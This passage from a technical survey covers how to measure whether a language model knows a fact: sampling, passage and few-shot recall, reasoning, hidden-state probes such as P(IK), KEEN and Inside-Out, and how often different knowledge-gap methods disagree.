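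The two rules somewhat exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowing. A model that passes any single task 90% of the time, independently, with or without a passage, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, even though the passage made no difference. Real results aren't independent, but the effect is visible in GPT-5's scores. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 passes both forward questions for 83%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. For a trainer whose example asks only for the bassist's name, the relevant figure is 83%.

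### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones, even when a model has encoded both. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers usually explained poor performance on rare facts by saying that models never stored them. That still seems right for small models, where the encoding gap is much larger.

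Reverse questions are harder for 12 of the 13 models. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and usually explain it by saying that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. Calderon and colleagues argue that the model does learn the connection but can't produce the answer when asked in reverse. When they gave the models four answer options, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine models they were easier. This is decent evidence that the models store something usable in both directions, though its strength depends on how plausible the wrong options were.

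None of the 104 comparisons between formal and casual versions of the questions showed a significant change in the overall success rate. This conflicts with the work on LAMA less than it seems to, because both versions were clear questions, while some of the LAMA templates barely expressed the relation. The overall rate can also stay similar when individual facts pass in one wording and fail in the other, which matters because a trainer has to decide about individual facts.

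### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones.

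Reasoning before answering can help a model recall even a simple fact, such as who played bass in a band. It isn't obvious why, since such a question leaves nothing to reason through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning a user can switch on and off. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both of their datasets, SimpleQA-Verified and a sample of EntityQuestions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. A model can therefore miss a fact in 100 direct attempts and still produce it after some reasoning, so repeated sampling without reasoning would label that fact Unknown.

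Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from simply generating more text. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra length matters, not only the switch to reasoning mode. The model apparently uses the additional tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and on SimpleQA-Verified anything beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

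The content of the reasoning helps too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming. Across both datasets, these lists of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning.

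Priming is risky because the model may invent the facts it primes itself with. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 32% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, the difference was much smaller, but reasoning with a false fact still led to fewer correct answers.

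Thinking is a less dependable test for the kind of model that people often finetune. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. This looks more like wider guessing than better recall. Even models trained to reason may not search their memory well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that such models recalled more when the prompt explicitly told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics, and that reinforcement learning could improve their recall further. A failure with thinking switched on is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks a fact than a failure without it, but it isn't proof.

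### Could the passage give the answer away?

The claim that GPT-5 has stored nearly everything in WikiProfile depends on the passage tasks, and a passage might help a model guess. When Cao and colleagues put a retrieved paragraph before each of LAMA's blanks, BERT's precision rose from 30.4% to 41.4%. The whole gain came from paragraphs that contained the answer, for which precision rose by 29 points, while it fell by 2 points for the rest. A paragraph can evidently reveal an answer without stating it, since precision was still 35.7% when the researchers masked the answer wherever it appeared in the paragraph. The improvement was largest where BERT could reconstruct the masked word from the surrounding text.

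To guard against this, WikiProfile ends the text before the answer appears, and the model that selected the facts was instructed to reject any that a reader could guess. The instructions give the example of an airline based in "Johannesburg, South Africa", where the country follows from the city. Facts like Paterson's name are harder to guess, since a list of the other band members hardly narrows down who the bassist was.

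Gemma 3 1B passed a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages don't make the answer easy to infer. But GPT-5 is much better at reading comprehension and may infer answers that Gemma 3 1B can't. Testing models on passages about events after their training data ends would measure this directly, because they could succeed only by inference. Without such a control, 95–98% is best treated as an upper estimate of what these models have stored, although guessing seems unlikely to explain most of it.

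Counting how often a fact appears in the training text would be more direct, but few researchers have access to that text for a large model. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of each test fact. Their fitted curve gives a 12% chance of a correct answer when the count is zero. They suggest that the models make educated guesses, or that the count missed some mentions. Blind guessing would explain the 12% equally well. Kissling and colleagues, who used the same test, report an average of 6.5 answer options for most of its relations, so a random pick would be right about 14% of the time.

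### After a few wrong answers

When a model fails direct questions about a fact, the chance that it has stored the fact anyway depends heavily on the model. According to the table of profiles, GPT-5 encodes about 88% of the facts it doesn't recall directly, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 27B and 36% for Gemma 3 4B. Calling such a fact unknown is therefore often correct for a small model, but with a large one the questions usually just failed to bring the fact out.

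These shares don't apply directly to SliCK's Unknown category, which has a much stricter definition. SliCK counts a fact as Known if at least one of 170 answers is correct, while WikiProfile requires a majority of correct answers to every question. A fact that the model gets right 30% of the time is therefore almost certainly Known under SliCK but not known in WikiProfile. Some of the facts that GPT-5 encodes but doesn't recall must be like this. The share of encoded facts is therefore probably smaller among SliCK's Unknown facts than among those WikiProfile counts as not known, but the WikiProfile results don't show what it is.

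A tester who wants stronger evidence can try different kinds of context before drawing more samples. A list of 50 pairs doesn't require the tester to write new wording, and it works for any relation with enough examples. Letting the model think before it answers is worth trying if its developers trained it to do so. The passage tasks come closest to testing whether the model has stored a fact. Together with the four questions, they take only 48 short answers per fact, compared with SliCK's 170. But they require a passage that states the fact and that the model probably saw in pretraining. Wikipedia has many such passages, while there are none in a company's internal documents, which are a common reason for finetuning.

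If the model recalls the fact in one of these contexts but not when asked a plain question, the fact belongs in its own category. The gold answer would not be entirely new to the model, so it is a different target from the name of a person the model has never read about. But the model can't currently answer the question as a user would ask it, so the fact isn't known in the everyday sense.

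## What can probes of hidden states find that answers do not show?

Repeated sampling and few-shot recall both judge a model by the text it produces, so a fact that no prompt brings out counts as unknown. With a probe, a tester can check the hidden states instead. The tester runs the model on some text, records the hidden state h at one layer and one token (usually the last), and computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

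where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until p is high for examples with the label 1 and low for examples with the label 0. The language model itself doesn't change. Testers usually train a probe for every layer and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples.

Most probes are linear. The usual reason, given in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), is that a simple probe can only read what a state encodes, while a more powerful one might learn the task itself. But a linear probe can miss information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports results for probes predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, would succeed when it reasoned at length. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network reached 0.76. Even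 an accurate probe shows only that a boundary in the hidden states separates two groups of examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats whether the model uses that information as a separate question.

The information a probe can extract also depends on the text given to the model. The probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly when that text is only a question, and it can estimate whether a proposed answer is correct when the text includes one.

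### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"). They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, and finetuned the whole model to predict the labels. This isn't strictly a probe, because finetuning changes the model's weights, but later probes that read only the question predict much the same thing.

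The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It did much worse on most tasks it hadn't trained on, scoring 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage.

P(IK) estimates whether the model will answer correctly, whatever the reason. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% after Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) also counts lucky guesses. A model that names a random number between 1 and 100 when asked for a composite one will be right about three quarters of the time, so its correct P(IK) is about 0.75. The training labels are estimates from sampled answers, so P(IK) has the same weaknesses as sampling. A question-only probe trained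 on such labels predicts what the answers would show, and its main advantage is that it doesn't need to generate them.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes also predicted this on other knowledge datasets, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' scores tended to be low when a model replied "I don't know", which suggests that they were measuring something like confidence.

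*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires no training. It asks the model whether it can answer the question, computes the probability of "Yes" from the hidden states at many layers and tokens, and takes a weighted average of these probabilities. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average AUROC over two factual datasets and one mathematical dataset was 0.67. On the mathematical problems, the method took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 181 seconds for methods that assess a generated answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still less accurate than those methods.

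A probe's accuracy can be misleading when the model fails most questions. In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) used small neural networks as probes to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer questions from Google searches correctly. Predictions made before the model answered were right for 73.8% of questions, and those made afterwards for about 75%. But Llama got only 27.5% of the questions right, so predicting failure every time would have been right 72.5% of the time. The probe was still informative, because Llama correctly answered about 54% of the questions the probe marked as answerable, twice its overall rate. If a trainer used the probe to identify known facts, nearly half of the facts it marked as known would be ones the model got wrong.

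### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to predict the share of questions about an entity, such as Napoleon, that a model answers correctly. KEEN uses only the model's hidden states for the entity's name, without using the question itself. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, then averaged the hidden states at the end of the name over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They used 3,472 entities, with about five questions each.

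For entities outside the training set, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy across six models. The correlation for Wikipedia page views was only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe captured more than popularity as measured by page views. But even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy between entities unexplained, and KEEN gives the same score for every fact about an entity. For example, a predicted accuracy of 55% on questions about Napoleon wouldn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. KEEN is therefore more useful for finding topics a model knows badly than for choosing individual finetuning targets.

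In one experiment, though, KEEN did detect something the answers didn't show. Gottesman and Geva finetuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores, from a probe trained before the finetuning, stayed about the same. The researchers picked 85 entities that showed this pattern, whose average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. They then took the hidden states of each name from an intermediate layer of the finetuned model and inserted them at its second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its original level.

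In this example of factual forgetting, the model still encoded the facts, but its later layers stopped it from producing them. The experiment can't show how common this is, because the researchers selected these entities for the mismatch. However, the recovered answers are stronger evidence than the KEEN scores because the model itself produced them.

### What a question gives away

A question-only probe may succeed because some questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size, A and B, pretrained on different data. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

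| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but much of its accuracy probably comes from how hard the question is in general. In a second test, each model was trained to predict the other's success. Model A predicted B's success slightly less well than B did (an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.872), while B predicted A's success as well as A did.

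A separate model can sometimes predict what a language model knows better than a probe of its hidden states can. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained sentence-embedding models to predict which true statements Llama 3.1 8B would judge correctly. The best embedding model reached an AUROC of 0.81 on one set of facts, against 0.61 for a probe of Llama's hidden states, and 0.69 against 0.59 on another. The embeddings contain nothing from inside Llama, so they must predict its success from the kind of fact. This works well enough for a rough screening of training data, but it also means that a probe's accurate predictions don't prove that it has found the fact inside the model.

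Prompt length can help predict whether a model's answer will be correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. The hidden states clearly contained more information about correctness than prompt length did, but we need the baseline to tell how much more.

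### Judging a proposed answer

P(True) needs no probe and comes from the same 2022 paper as P(IK). The original prompt offers two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

Kadavath and colleagues mostly used P(True) on answers that the model itself had sampled. Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, and adding examples improved the calibration. On tasks with short answers, showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them made its judgements considerably better. A poor P(True) score may therefore come from a poor prompt.

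*LUMOS* (2026) measures knowledge with a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of a question and a proposed answer. The probe's training data contains one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, so the probe can't use a question's difficulty to tell the two labels apart. The measure is the probe's average score for correct answers to new questions. This average leaves out the scores of incorrect answers, so it can't show whether a correct answer that scored 0.6 was far above the alternatives or below all of them.

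### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues solve this problem in *Inside-Out* by comparing answers to the same question. Their score K is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They also use a stricter score, K*, which is 1 if the method does this for every pair and 0 otherwise.

These scores lead to a definition of hidden knowledge. An external scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

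average K of an internal method > highest average K of any external method + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out differences due to chance.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 per question, and another model judged every distinct answer. The gold answer was missing for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

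The probe was compared with three external methods: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The adjustment takes the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens, so longer answers don't score lower just because of their length.

The labels for the probe came from 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. The greedy answer served as the correct example, and the researchers sampled more answers to the same question at temperature 2 to find a wrong one. If they had simply labelled the model's ordinary answers as right or wrong, the right ones would mostly have come from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, so the probe could have learned to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether this would have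 happened in their experiment.

The probe had a higher average K than every external method for all three models and all four relations. P(True) was always the best external method, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because P(True) worked well for Llama.

For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. In only about a sixth of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2% of all questions if the gold answer must also have a generation probability below 1%. Random ranking would produce far fewer such cases. For the spouse questions, which had more than 200 distinct candidates each on average, it would put the gold answer first less than 0.5%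 of the time.

K can be high even when the probe doesn't put a correct answer first. If nine of 200 incorrect candidates outrank the only correct one, K is 191/200, or about 0.96, but anyone who picks the top candidate gets a wrong answer. The researchers also measured how often each way of picking an answer was right:

| Answer chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
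| Most common sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, gold answer included | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| A correct sample, whenever there was one | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from using the probe to find the correct answer, so the probe mainly improved Gemma's overall ranking of answers.

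### The Volvo question, pair by pair

The Volvo B58 question shows which pairs each method gains and loses. Each of the two correct answers is paired with the same four incorrect ones.

| Scoring method | Incorrect answers below "Volvo Buses" | Incorrect answers below "Volvo" | K | K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2/8 | 0 |
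| P(True) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 5/8 | 0 |
| Probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8/8 | 1 |

The adjustment for length puts one pair in the wrong order because it raises "BMW Group" to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110. The probe's margin between "Volvo" (0.080) and "BMW Group" (0.065) is also small.

K depends on the judge's labels as well as the scores. If the judge had marked "Volvo" as incorrect, there would be five pairs, all involving "Volvo Buses". The generation probability would then score 0/5, P(True) 4/5 and the probe 5/5. K* is even more sensitive, since one wrong label can change it from 1 to 0. Human checks suggest that the judge was very accurate overall, but about 9% of the manufacturers it accepted as correct were wrong.

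### Other reasons for a good ranking

A model can be confident that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, so Gekhman and colleagues don't treat success at classifying individual answers as evidence of knowledge. A probe could classify answers well by detecting the model's uncertainty, or by detecting that the question is about someone famous. They argue that ranking the candidate answers to one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact.

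The reason is easiest to see if we split the probe's score, before the function σ, into two parts:

score(q, a) = u(q) + v(q, a).

The part u of the score depends only on the question q, while v also depends on the answer a. When we subtract the scores of two answers to the same question, u cancels. So if the subject's fame, the question's length and the model's general uncertainty about the question affect only u, they can't change the order of the candidates.

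*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this reasoning in a different kind of model, one that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Across questions, surface features of the text predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. In comparisons between two answers to the same question, the hidden states still carried a signal of correctness.

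But comparing answers to one question doesn't remove cues in the answers. In the Volvo example, the two correct answers are the only candidates that repeat a word from the question. A probe that had learned to favour repeated words would rank them first without any knowledge of buses. Spouses often share a surname, so the same cue could help on questions about spouses. But the probe also beat the external methods on questions about authors and record labels, where repeated words are much less likely to help, so this cue can't explain the whole result.

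A probe could also pick up cues from how its training examples were chosen. The correct examples were greedy answers that exactly matched names in the dataset, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe could therefore partly learn to recognise answers that the model finds likely. That would not explain the 9% of questions where the gold answer ranked first, because the model finds those answers very unlikely. The probe could also learn to recognise how the dataset writes names, which would favour a gold answer that the researchers had added by hand.

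The gold answer might also rank first by elimination. Suppose a model knows nothing about an obscure politician's marriage, and all its guesses are famous people whose spouses it does know. If the probe gives those guesses low scores, the gold answer could rank first simply because it is an unfamiliar name and the model has no information that rules it out. K* would then be 1 even though the model had never learned the fact. A tester could check for both problems by adding wrong candidates taken from the gold answers to other questions about the same relation. These would be in the dataset's format, and many would be equally unfamiliar.

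The definition of "hidden" knowledge compares the probe with every possible external method, but the experiment tested only three. The probe learned from 2,000 questions, while P(True) used a plain instruction with no solved examples and no list of the model's other answers. Such a list helped in the 2022 experiments, so a better prompt might narrow the gap, just as passages resembling pretraining text can bring out facts that a plain question doesn't. The results are good evidence that the hidden states contain more information about correct answers than these three scores reveal, but weaker evidence that no prompt could reveal that information.

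### Are the hidden states behind a correct answer stable?

*Inside-Out* used one phrasing of each question. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how hidden states change when a question's phrasing, format, surrounding context or language changes. The study tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, with 76,766 variants in total, and recorded the hidden state just before the first token of each answer.

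Some changes affect all questions in a similar way. Translating them into another language, for example, may shift every hidden state in roughly the same direction. Shi and colleagues estimated these shared shifts from other items and removed them. They then measured how far each item had still moved from its position under the original question, and divided this by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If d is the result, averaged over the later layers, their stability score is

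LSS = 1 / (1 + d).

Latent state stability (LSS) measures how little a fact's hidden state moves when someone asks about it differently. A score of 1 means no movement, and a score of 0.5 means the state has moved as far as the typical distance between two different facts. Nine of the 16 models averaged below 0.5 on factual questions, so a change in how someone asks can move a fact's hidden state a long way.

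Qwen2.5 7B recalled stable facts more reliably when questions were varied in new ways. Among the items it answered correctly in their original form, accuracy on the new kinds of variants was 83.8% for items with high stability and 66.3% for those with low stability. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model knows the fact if the hidden state behind it is unstable. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. From the 14B to the 32B version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811, while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

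Obscure facts may be both less stable and harder to recall, so these results don't show that instability causes the errors. Knowing an item's own movement also helped only modestly in predicting whether its answer would change. It added just 1.2 AUROC points (out of 100) to predictions that already used the model, the type of fact and the kind of variant.

Replacing hidden states gave more direct evidence. While the model processed a variant of a question, the experiment replaced its hidden state with the one from the original question, or from a different question about the same relation. In the last quarter of the layers, the state from the same fact recovered the right answer 87% of the time, and the state from another fact 7% of the time. Around the middle of the model, the rates were about equal (38% and 36%). The later states clearly carry the particular answer. But they come just before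 the model produces it, so the swap may mostly transfer an answer the model has already computed, and it is weak evidence about how the model stores the fact.

A probe's score for a fact may apply to only one phrasing of the question. The probe could indicate that the model knows the fact when the question is worded as in the training data, but not when a user words it differently. Anyone using a probe to choose finetuning targets therefore has good reason to average its scores over several phrasings, even if only three or four.

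## How often do the methods disagree, and how can one be tested against another?

These tests can give opposite results for the same fact. A trainer would then choose the gold answer as the finetuning target under one test and "I don't know" under another.

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often six methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge contradict each other. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They tested Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each dataset, they used 1,000 questions to set thresholds and train a classifier, and another 1,000 for testing.

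A method accepts a question if its result indicates that the model knows the answer, and otherwise rejects the question. The table shows each method's criterion and its results for Mistral on HellaSwag.

| Method | Rejects a question if | Questions rejected | Rejected questions that Mistral got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the model's answer has a probability below a threshold | 54.1% | 68.6% |
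| Stated confidence | the model states a confidence below a threshold | 99.4% | 63.2% |
| Hidden states | a classifier trained on them predicts a wrong answer | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Self-reflection | the model calls its own answer false | 44.2% | 67.4% |
| More information | the model says it needs more information | 6.4% | 62.5% |
| None of the above | the model picks this added option | 6.8% | 72.1% |

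Self-reflection is close to P(True), and the hidden-state classifier is a kind of probe. None of the six methods compares repeated answers with a gold answer, so the study did not test SliCK.

### What the 7% counts

To compare two methods, Zhao and colleagues used decision consistency, the share of questions on which both make the same decision. With A₁ and A₂ as the sets of questions that each method accepts, and R₁ and R₂ as the sets that each rejects,

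decision consistency = (|A₁ ∩ A₂| + |R₁ ∩ R₂|) / number of questions.

The lowest agreement was 7%, which occurred with Mistral on HellaSwag both between stated confidence and "none of the above" and between hidden states and "more information". The rejection rates alone force agreement to be about this low, whichever questions each method rejected. Stated confidence rejected 994 of the 1,000 questions and "none of the above" rejected 68, so the two methods could agree on between 62 and 74 questions. For the other pair, the range is 51 to 77.

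Two completely unrelated methods with the first pair's rejection rates would agree on about 7.3% of questions. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and it is close to zero for both pairs. The decisions were therefore unrelated, which is less alarming than a contradiction but no more useful to a trainer.

High agreement can be misleading for the same reason. "More information" and "none of the above" agreed most across the study, with a decision consistency between 62% and 89%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two methods draw on a similar signal. But with Mistral on HellaSwag, both methods reject so few questions that they have to agree on at least 87% of all questions.

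Mistral got about 63% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, so about 63% of the answers would also be wrong in a set of questions rejected at random. The last column of the table shows that no method did much better, so the methods detected little of what Mistral knew on this dataset. HellaSwag also tests common sense more than facts. MMLU is closer to the facts a trainer would have to sort, and on it stated confidence and "none of the above" agreed on 54% of questions for the same model.

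### The same method twice

Methods disagree partly because some of them give inconsistent results when repeated. Zhao and colleagues repeated each method after adding spaces, introducing a typo or changing the order of the answer options, none of which affects what the model knows.

For this comparison they used a stricter measure. The overlap of rejections is the number of questions rejected both times, divided by the number rejected at least once:

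overlap of rejections = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|.

They calculated the same overlap for accepted questions and took the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either overlap is low.

When researchers shuffled the MMLU answer options for Mistral, the token-probability method's reported agreement with its original decisions fell to about 40%. That figure is the harmonic mean of two overlaps, 0.72 for accepted questions and 0.28 for rejected ones. Yet 75% of the decisions stayed the same. In round numbers, the method accepted 650 of the 1,000 questions both times, rejected 100 both times and changed its decision on 250. Those 250 matter most for choosing targets, because reordering the options would have switched each target between the gold answer and "I don't know".

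Solved examples can also change the result for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Adding one easy example, such as 2 + 2, reduced the mean overlap for "more information" to 0.04 with Mistral on MMLU. In the example, the reply to "Do you need more information?" was "No", and Mistral probably copied it.

Thresholds caused further instability because the procedure for choosing them sometimes produced values as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly everything, or as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly everything. Zhao and colleagues replaced such values with 0.5. For stated confidence on HellaSwag, this raised the mean overlap after shuffling from 0.05 to 0.48, while the share of unchanged decisions stayed at 79%. Before the correction, the method looked fairly consistent mainly because it rejected almost every question.

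### SliCK against P(True)

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) compared SliCK with P(True) by checking which better predicted what a model could answer after finetuning. For P(True), they asked PaLM 2-S whether the gold answer to each of 10,481 test questions was correct, and labelled a fact Unknown if the probability of "True" was below a threshold. They tried every possible threshold so that they could compare the methods when both labelled 33% of facts Unknown, which was SliCK's share.

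When both methods labelled the same share of facts Unknown, the finetuned model correctly answered far more of the facts P(True) had labelled Unknown than of those the other method had. None of the test facts appeared in the finetuning data, so unless the model guessed, it must have known the facts it answered correctly before finetuning. Gekhman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one model.

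P(True) did much better in the later hidden-knowledge study, *Inside-Out*, where it ranked answers more accurately than their generation probability did for every model and relation. The two results are compatible because the 2024 comparison used P(True) to predict which answers the model would produce, while *Inside-Out* used it to test whether the model could recognise the correct answer among several. On the Volvo question, for example, P(True) accepted "Volvo Buses", an answer that Gemma never generated. When the share of Unknown facts is fixed, each such fact that P(True) leaves out of the Unknown group is replaced by another, which the model may be able to produce.

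The 2024 study also compared scores across questions, while *Inside-Out* only compared answers to the same question. A model might tend to reply "True" when asked about countries and "False" when asked about record labels. This tendency would not affect the ranking of five record labels for one band, but a single threshold for all questions would label too many facts about record labels Unknown and too few about countries.

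The comparison also favoured SliCK in two ways. First, SliCK and the final test both required an exact match with the gold answer. If the dataset writes a name in an unusual form, a model that knows the fact can fail both tests, and SliCK's wrong label will look correct. Second, the published prompt for P(True) has no solved examples, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that examples improved its calibration. The result is good evidence that sampling predicts later answers better than this version of P(True), but it doesn't show which method better detects what the model has stored.

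### One fact, four tests

An invented fact shows how the main methods can disagree. The question is "Who designed Tarn Street Library?", the gold answer is "Ines Calloway", and the model's most likely wrong answer is "Peter Lorne".

| Test | Calloway | Lorne | Passes the cut-off? | Calloway ahead of Lorne? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with SliCK | 0 of 170 answers | 131 of 170 answers | no | no |
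| Few-shot recall after a list of 50 buildings and their architects | 7 of 10 lists | 2 of 10 lists | yes | yes |
| P(True) | 0.91 | 0.94 | yes | no |
| Probe | 0.31 | 0.08 | no | yes |

The cut-offs are at least one correct answer for SliCK, more than half for few-shot recall, and 0.5 for P(True) and the probe.

Sampling and few-shot recall disagree because they test different senses of knowing. The model can supply Calloway's name after a long list of similar pairs, but not when asked in the usual way. Neither result is a mistake, and more samples with the same prompts probably wouldn't make them agree. A trainer has to decide which sense matters for the finetuned model. If users will ask plain questions, sampling better predicts what they will see.

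P(True) and the probe disagree at the cut-off of 0.5, but their results swap if the trainer compares the scores for Calloway and Lorne instead. The model and its scores stay the same, so the change comes only from the decision rule. A trainer can remove part of this problem by setting the thresholds so that each method labels the same share of facts Unknown, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Equal overall shares don't correct for tendencies that differ between relations, so it is safer to set the shares separately for each relation.

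Random variation matters most for facts near a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is more than half correct, and the model's true success rate with these lists is 60%. In a test with ten lists, it will still miss the cut-off about 37% of the time. Noise also limits how well two methods can agree. If two tests measure exactly the same thing but each mislabels a random 10% of facts, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of facts, so a disagreement rate of 18% would not show that they measure different things. Running each test twice with new samples or examples estimates this noise.

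A yes-or-no label can also hide whether a model has no answer or a wrong one, which matters for finetuning. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a category, "neither", for statements that a model has too little information to judge. A statement belongs there if its probability and that of its negation both fall below their thresholds. A low score for Calloway might mean that the model has no information about who designed the library, or that it has learned a different name. The 131 answers of "Peter Lorne" suggest the second, so training on "Ines Calloway" would have to displace an existing answer.

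### Checking the labels against later answers

Nobody can look inside a model and read off the list of facts it knows, so researchers have to validate these methods indirectly. One way is to finetune the model on other facts and see whether the labels predict its answers. In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set that had the same mix of categories as the whole dataset. They measured accuracy at the point in training when the model did best on a separate development set:

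| Category before finetuning | Correct after finetuning |
|---|---|
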